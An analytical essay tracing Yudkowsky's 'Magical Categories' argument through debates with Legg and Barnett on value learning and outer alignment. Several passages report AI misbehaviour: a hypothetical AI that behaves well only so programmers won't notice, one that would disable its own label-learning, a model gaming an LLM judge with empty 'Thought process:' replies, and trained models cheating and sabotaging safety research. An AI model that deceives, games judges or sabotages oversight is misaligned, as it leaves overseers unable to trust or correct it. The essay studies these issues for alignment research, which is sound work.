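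Yudkowsky describes the labels as a shadow that the teacher's concept casts on the examples. The labels therefore don't reflect considerations that played no part in the labeling. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to let her die. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not help an AI decide whether ending her life support was murder, because no ancient Greek was on life support and nobody would have thought about such cases while labeling the pictures.

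Yudkowsky finds two fallacies in Hibbard's confidence. The first is underestimating how complicated a concept is when people have developed it to serve something they value. People's purposes affect what they judge to be a smile. Someone who thinks a smiley face is obviously not a smile might, when sorting paintings, say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, though she is only paint. The second fallacy is anthropomorphic optimism. Counting smiley faces as smiles would be a terrible way to carry out Hibbard's plan, so Hibbard, like the biologists, didn't expect an intelligent process to do it.

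Yudkowsky called the overall mistake the fallacy of magical categories. He wrote that the "real problem of Friendly AI" is communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good". Readers later interpreted that sentence in very different ways.

A later commenter suggested that, since some classifiers can detect when an input is unlike anything in their training data, the AI could stop and ask a person about its first molecular smiley face. This would help in many cases. As the commenter acknowledged, it fails when the AI has no internal measure of the difference that matters, like a color-blind inspector asked to remove the red parts. Someone would also still have to design the AI's goals so that it asks.

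### A perfect concept of a smile

Yudkowsky argues that the result would be a disaster even if the AI learned to classify every facial expression exactly as Hibbard would, because smiles were not what Hibbard wanted. A weak AI can produce smiles only by pleasing people, but a superintelligent one could remove people's faces, wire the faces into permanent smiles and copy them.

This objection doesn't depend on the counting and is probably the stronger of the two. Several commenters thought the molecular smiley faces distracted from it. One called them among the worst examples Yudkowsky could have chosen and suggested instead the example of an AI that drugs the water supply to make everyone content. Another expected a superintelligent AI to recognize happy people and worried that it would tile the universe with them.

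Another comment corrected Yudkowsky's account of the AI's early good behavior. The few smiles a weak AI could get by pleasing its programmers would be trivial compared with the number it could make after taking control. Once it understood this, its main reason to behave well would be to keep the programmers from noticing. Good behavior during training would then be poor evidence that the training had worked.

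### Shane Legg's reply

The most substantial disagreement in the comments came from Shane Legg, a researcher on theories of machine intelligence who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Legg agreed that maximizing happy faces was a bad goal, but thought that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine would not confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident. He argued that the tank network had failed because it learned from scratch on a few biased photographs. A machine with wide experience of the world would form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness, including things people cannot define. People could then open up its "brain", find those concepts and make them its goals, which Legg suspected would not be "all that hard".

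Yudkowsky replied that no single abstraction is the right one for a given thing. An apple, for example, is a red object, a product of evolution and an economic resource. He accepted that some concepts help any mind predict the world, but thought that others matter only to a mind with certain values. If he saw a bareheaded motorcyclist weaving through traffic, he would think that the rider needs a helmet. He would think so because he cares whether the rider lives, even though the thought doesn't help him predict what the rider will do.

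Legg answered that people constantly express moral views, in soap operas, politics and phone calls with friends, and that much of what they do can't be explained without those views. A machine would therefore need a good model of human morality whatever its goals were. Legg added that having the model would not make the machine adopt that morality.

Yudkowsky agreed that the AI would model people's moral reasoning accurately. But he objected that a model built for prediction would capture what makes humans say yes, which can include cocaine, bribes and arguments with hidden flaws. He treated "right" as a fixed standard, meaning what people's reasoning would arrive at if they knew the facts and had time to reflect. An AI can predict people who don't know the facts and won't get the time without working out what they would conclude. He compared this to predicting a man who believes there is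 a diamond in a safe he can't open. The AI needs to know what the man believes, but not whether the diamond is there.

Yudkowsky also conceded that the step from a predictive model of people to an idealized version of their morality might be fairly short, and that programmers might be able to take it themselves, perhaps with a manageable amount of further learning. An AI could then get most of the information it needed by observing people. In that case, Legg's proposal would fail only if programmers stopped at the predictive model.

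Researchers can now attempt the step that Legg expected to be easy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading out the concepts that a language model represents partway through its computation. Anthropic has also trained Claude, its language model, to translate its own internal activity into readable text. Legg was right that capable models would form many human concepts and that people could find some of those concepts inside them.

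Building a model's goals from those concepts would require a deeper understanding of the model. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a concern that models will do more reasoning without writing it out, so people will catch fewer problems by reading what they write. The team's tools help monitor models and investigate why they misbehaved, but are not yet reliable enough to be a main defense. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

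Legg's plan also requires a more accurate concept than monitoring does. A monitor can be useful if it catches most bad behavior, but a concept of kindness used as a goal has to stay accurate while a powerful system searches for whatever fits it best. That search is likely to find any case where the concept is wrong.

### The chess analogy

*Magical Categories* compares training an AI on good and bad things to training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves and expecting it to produce winning ones. Yudkowsky wrote that people in the 1950s thought AI might be that simple, but that it turned out not to be.

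Zack Davis, a writer on LessWrong, later argued that this passage had aged badly, since it more or less describes how AlphaZero learned. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, began with only the rules of chess and played against itself. Its network learned to predict which moves were best and who would win, and AlphaZero became stronger than the best conventional chess program of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that the passage had aged less well than others but pointed out that such systems also search through possible continuations before moving. Another participant cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier program for the board game Go. One of its networks, choosing moves without search, won 85% of its games against a strong Go program that did search. Habryka then accepted that a network trained only to classify could probably play decent chess.

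In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to play chess at grandmaster level from examples. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, score the possible moves in each position, which gave about 15 billion labeled examples. The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess without looking ahead through possible moves. This is very close to the method Yudkowsky had ridiculed, so chess no longer supports his argument.

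It doesn't refute the argument either, because the labels came from Stockfish, which scores positions by searching and can score any legal position, however strange. If the network misjudges an unfamiliar position, a programmer can have Stockfish score it and add the result to the training data. The rules of chess also settle who has won. Nobody has an engine that can score a case like Terri Schiavo's, and the people who would have to label it disagree.

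## Outer alignment, value learning and the dispute over language models

After 2008, researchers looked for better ways to get human judgments into a machine. Some of their work cites *Magical Categories*, but much of it only resembles the post. The two kinds are easy to confuse because Yudkowsky's colleagues wrote so much of the work.

### From the posts to value learning

Yudkowsky restated the argument in a 2011 conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, which recounts his dispute with Hibbard, including the example of molecular smiley faces. Nate Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, cites that paper for the claim that human values are complex. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced Soares's paper on 29 January as the last of six reports setting out the institute's research agenda. Soares also cites Hibbard's plan and his later retraction of it, and takes the tank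 story from a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. Soares's bibliography does not include *Magical Categories*. He worked at MIRI and had very likely read it, but the documented link to Yudkowsky's argument is the 2011 paper.

Two technical posts from the autumn of 2015 link to *Magical Categories*. One, dated 28 September, is about quantilizers, an idea of the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from the actions a trusted source, such as a person, might take, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of them instead of always taking the one with the highest score. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the person, so the expected harm grows by a factor of at most 1/q. If one in a million of the person's plans would be disastrous, a machine choosing from the top 1% runs a risk of at most one in 10,000. But it will rarely find a plan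 that the person would almost never have considered.

The other post, dated 2 October, is about conservative classifiers, which draw a narrow boundary around the positive examples. Such a classifier would exclude a molecular smiley face from the category "smile" simply because it is unlike any smile the teacher showed.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) supplied the terms that most people now use for these problems. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the designers want. Inner alignment means that the trained system pursues that objective rather than some other goal that happened to score well in training. The 2008 posts predate these terms, which fit them imperfectly. If Hibbard's happiness recognizer accepted smiley faces, the machine's reward would be wrong, which is an outer failure. But the reward would be wrong because the recognizer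 had generalized badly from its examples, which is also how inner failures arise.

### Asking a person which concept was meant

Soares describes a machine that models the world, rates the outcomes it could bring about, and revises those ratings as people give it labeled examples. Since the labels will always fit more than one concept, the machine should identify cases where those concepts differ and ask its operators about them.

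The best question rules out half of the remaining concepts. With the four-pixel images, ten labels left 64 concepts, and narrowing those to one takes six questions. Only six images were still unlabeled, so the machine would have to ask about all of them. If its inductive bias had left just two plausible concepts, one question would have been enough. A machine that can ask people questions therefore still needs a good inductive bias.

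The bias also has to include the right concept among the candidates. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, illustrates this with a version of the tank story in which the tanks were photographed in sunshine. A machine that has settled on brightness shows its user random pixels at medium brightness. The confused user answers "not a tank" each time, so the machine concludes that only very bright pictures contain tanks. Soares worried that a machine might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about hills, and ask whether happy-looking people need brains only after the programmers had lost interest.

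A commenter on the Arbital entry thought this underrated the machine, because a fairly sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two proposed classifications. The problem therefore seemed to the commenter to be motivation rather than learning. Another participant replied that a machine can't rely on knowing what a "user" is, or what users want, while it is still learning those things.

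Soares also saw a problem with motivation. Suppose the machine gives high ratings to worlds full of smiling animatronic dolls and predicts that more labels would lower those ratings. It then has a reason to disable the part of itself that learns from labels. Its concepts might also change so that the labels no longer match them. Programmers who want diamonds could label outcomes by counting carbon atoms, but the machine could then adopt a better physics with protons, neutrons and electrons, and fail to find any carbon in it.

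### Barnett's argument

By 2023 people could ask GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, moral questions and usually get sensible answers. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger should therefore consider alignment easier than they had thought.

Barnett distinguished understanding human values from putting them in a usable form, since a machine that understands them might lie or stay silent. Value specification requires a function that people can consult about whether an outcome is good, and that could in principle be connected to a maximizer. Getting a machine to care about the function's answers is a separate problem. Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand people and thought it would be hard to make it care. But he remembered MIRI also treating specification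 as hard, and he thought GPT-4 was close to providing a function about as good as an ordinary person's judgment.

There is good evidence for that memory. In 2015 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "is no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. The first difficulty he gave was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. Barnett guessed that MIRI had expected machines to master language only just before they became dangerous, too late to help. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another commenter's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict that GPT-4's command of language would come so early.

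### "It knows but doesn't care"

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had missed the step of getting human values into the machine's goals. Those values are complicated, and he argued that getting so much detail into the goals is much harder than getting it into the machine's predictions. He compared GPT-4's moral knowledge to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would need bearings, but better ones are no reason to expect it to work.

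Soares argued that answering moral dilemmas as well as a person does is far from identifying something a superintelligence could safely maximize, which most people couldn't do either. But Soares also thought that value learning was not very hard if designers could point a machine at people and have it work out what they would want on reflection, and that most of the difficulty lay in pointing a machine at anything at all. Bensinger said that getting a machine to fill a cauldron was a toy problem. Nobody could write a simple formal description of a powerful optimizer that fills a cauldron and stops, and MIRI had hoped the puzzle would annoy someone into finding one.

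Another critic of Barnett noted that a short program could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and that nobody considers this progress on alignment. Others replied that a stranger would be slow and know nothing about the decision, while a language model built into an AI could follow the AI's whole train of thought.

In the May 2024 note on his parable of the burning building, Yudkowsky denied that it was about what AIs can't do, writing that if it had been, "the central example would have used an AI". One reader found this denial implausible. In a longer comment the same year, Yudkowsky put the amount of information that has to get into whatever steers the system at perhaps 13,333 bits, though he said the exact number doesn't matter as long as it is between a hundred and a billion. He added that the parable doesn't imply anything about how hard this is,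 and that people might simply be able to type in 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

In the design Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008, a planner gets its scores from a separate component. If that component calls GPT-4, a few lines of code put the 13,333 bits into the steering, so Barnett is right about that design. But a language model trained to act has no separate scoring component, and nobody can check what steers it by reading the code.

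About a year after his post, Barnett conceded that careless wording had invited misreadings, and restated his main point. He said that around 2015, many people on LessWrong expected developers to give a general AI a specific goal, which it would then follow rigidly to some disastrous extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users mean. This claim is easier to test, and it addresses Yudkowsky's reply more directly because it covers what models do, not only what they can judge.

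### What *Magical Categories* supports

Zack Davis had already challenged the reply with a passage from the 2008 post. Yudkowsky wrote there that the novice thinks the problem is coercing an AI to do what you want, whereas "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". The boundaries of categories such as "good" have to be communicated, but no training data from the AI's "childhood" can fully mark them out. Davis took this to mean that the AI won't care about goodness because it won't know what goodness is. If labeled data can't teach it, the AI will search for plans that are high in something else. Davis argued that the strategic picture changes if labeled data turns out to teach goodness much better than people expected in 2008, but he did not conclude that alignment was easy.

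Oliver Habryka had insisted that Yudkowsky's side had spent a decade explaining that the AI would know and not care. When he was shown this passage, he called it a decent quotation and conceded that the view might have changed between 2008 and 2013, when "the problem is to make it care" was a common refrain. He also thought that Yudkowsky, like most people, had been surprised by how well the AIs of 2022 learned fuzzy human concepts. But he stressed the word "childhood", because he thought an AI's grasp of goodness matters while people can still shape its goals. He doubted that an AI would grasp it by then, because people's values change as they reflect on them and even a very smart person can't fully say what "good" means.

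The rest of the post mostly supports Davis and Barnett's account of the history. Both fallacies that Yudkowsky finds in Hibbard concern the concept being taught. He ridicules connecting a classifier to an expected utility maximizer, but only because the classifier will be wrong. He never questions whether the maximizer would pursue what the classifier rewards. Even the AI that learns Hibbard's concept of a smile perfectly, and then wires people's faces into permanent smiles, has exactly the goal its makers gave it. So the post doesn't support the claim that the hard part was always making an AI care about a chosen goal.

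Yudkowsky is right, however, that he never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. He told Legg so in the comments under the same post. In a 2015 report, Soares explicitly distinguished knowing what was intended from caring about it, using the example of people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and go on using contraceptives. But the report's abstract also says that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed" and that the program might not fit what people intended, so MIRI was worried about both problems.

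GPT-4 does not meet all the requirements Yudkowsky set out in his 2008 post. He wanted a boundary that would hold in cases nobody had imagined, and thought finding it would take "full-fledged moral arguments". He also wrote that a solution would have to go beyond learning from human-labeled examples. Language models have done this in part, since most of what they know about morality comes from text that nobody labeled for the purpose. But developers still use labels and scores to shape how the models act, and Yudkowsky distrusted that step.

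### Does a learned judge survive optimization?

Whether Barnett's function is good enough depends partly on how it holds up when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022 by letting one large reward model, a network that scores answers, stand in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then selected answers that the imitations scored highly. In the simplest version, a language model writes n answers and the imitation picks the best. If d measures how far this selection has moved from the model's ordinary output (the square root of a standard statistical distance), the true score improves by

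gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the imitation. The gain peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance, the formula gives no gain at all, even though the imitation's own scores are still going up. Larger imitations could take more optimization before the true score fell.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yulai Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent case, in which one language model was trained on reasoning problems while another judged whether its answers matched the correct ones. The model in training stopped solving the problems and wrote only openings such as "Thought process:", because the judge accepted them. The researchers tried ten such empty responses on a range of judges and five sets of problems, and some judges accepted them up to 80% of the time. They then retrained a judge with about 20,000 empty responses marked as wrong, and it accepted almost none.

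The failure supports Soares's distinction between judging well and being safe to optimize. A person would not mistake a heading for a solution, so nobody had thought to guard against that error, which is close to Yudkowsky's worry about molecular smiley faces. The repair supports Barnett's view, since it took only a modest amount of data once someone had noticed the problem. But checking an answer against a key is much simpler than judging whether a future is good, and the researchers could see immediately that the answers were empty.

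There is also disagreement about how accurately an AI's values must match human ones. The worry, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls "extremal Goodhart", is that two measures that agree in ordinary cases may diverge when a search reaches extreme ones. He points out that this does not conclusively show that values must be exactly right, and that the argument may prove too much, because people's values also differ from one another's. If every small difference ruined the outcome under extreme optimization, most people would be as dangerous to each other as a paperclip maximizer. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than a paperclip maximizer if they had that much power, which suggests that some errors are survivable. If so, Barnett's standard of ordinary human judgment looks more reasonable.

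An experiment could nearly settle this. Researchers would have increasingly strong systems search for outputs that a learned judge scores highly, then give independent people plenty of time and tools to examine the top-scoring results. If better judges kept real quality rising however hard the systems searched, Barnett's function would be adequate. Soares would be right if each repaired judge failed again when the systems searched harder, in ways that were more difficult to notice.

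### Do models pursue what they can judge?

Yudkowsky has a general reason to expect an AI to acquire knowledge without the matching goals. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but not at goals that fit the tests and go wrong elsewhere. One commenter objected that training can penalize bad goals too. If half of a model's training examples reward good behavior, training penalizes bad behavior just as it penalizes false beliefs. This is true of any behavior the trainers score, but a model that wants to help people and a model that wants a high score may behave identically on all those examples.

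In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues showed how far a model can generalize from narrow training. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant inserted security holes without telling the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, though the code was just as insecure.

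Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later found a pattern of internal activity, associated with morally questionable characters, that controlled much of the effect. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behavior. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a related result after training a model on real coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. When the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to sabotage safety research, which it attempted in 12% of trials. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehavior by 75 to 90%, though it still cheated.

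These results partly support both sides. The models had evidently formed broad concepts of good and bad conduct, as Legg predicted, and a little training could move their behavior in either direction. This favors Barnett's position, because it suggests that developers can use such concepts. But the trainers had labeled only code, and what the models learned about everything else depended on their inductive bias, as Yudkowsky said it would. Training on 6,000 coding tasks is also unlikely to have erased GPT-4o's knowledge that enslaving people is wrong, so its behavior no longer matched its knowledge.

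An AI's motives might matter less than Yudkowsky assumes. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025) argues that an AI's motives can be quite alien as long as it behaves safely at every dangerous opportunity it actually meets. The essay concedes that an AI could still fake good behavior during training, or find a harmful plan that its scruples don't cover.

Researchers can test what training has made a model pursue by giving it tasks where the user's wishes conflict with getting the highest score, telling it about the conflict, and giving it good reason to believe that nobody will check. If stronger models followed users' wishes more reliably, training would be making them pursue what they can judge users to want. If they pursued the score, or followed users' wishes only when they thought they were being watched, Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing what people value and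 caring about it would describe the systems people are building.
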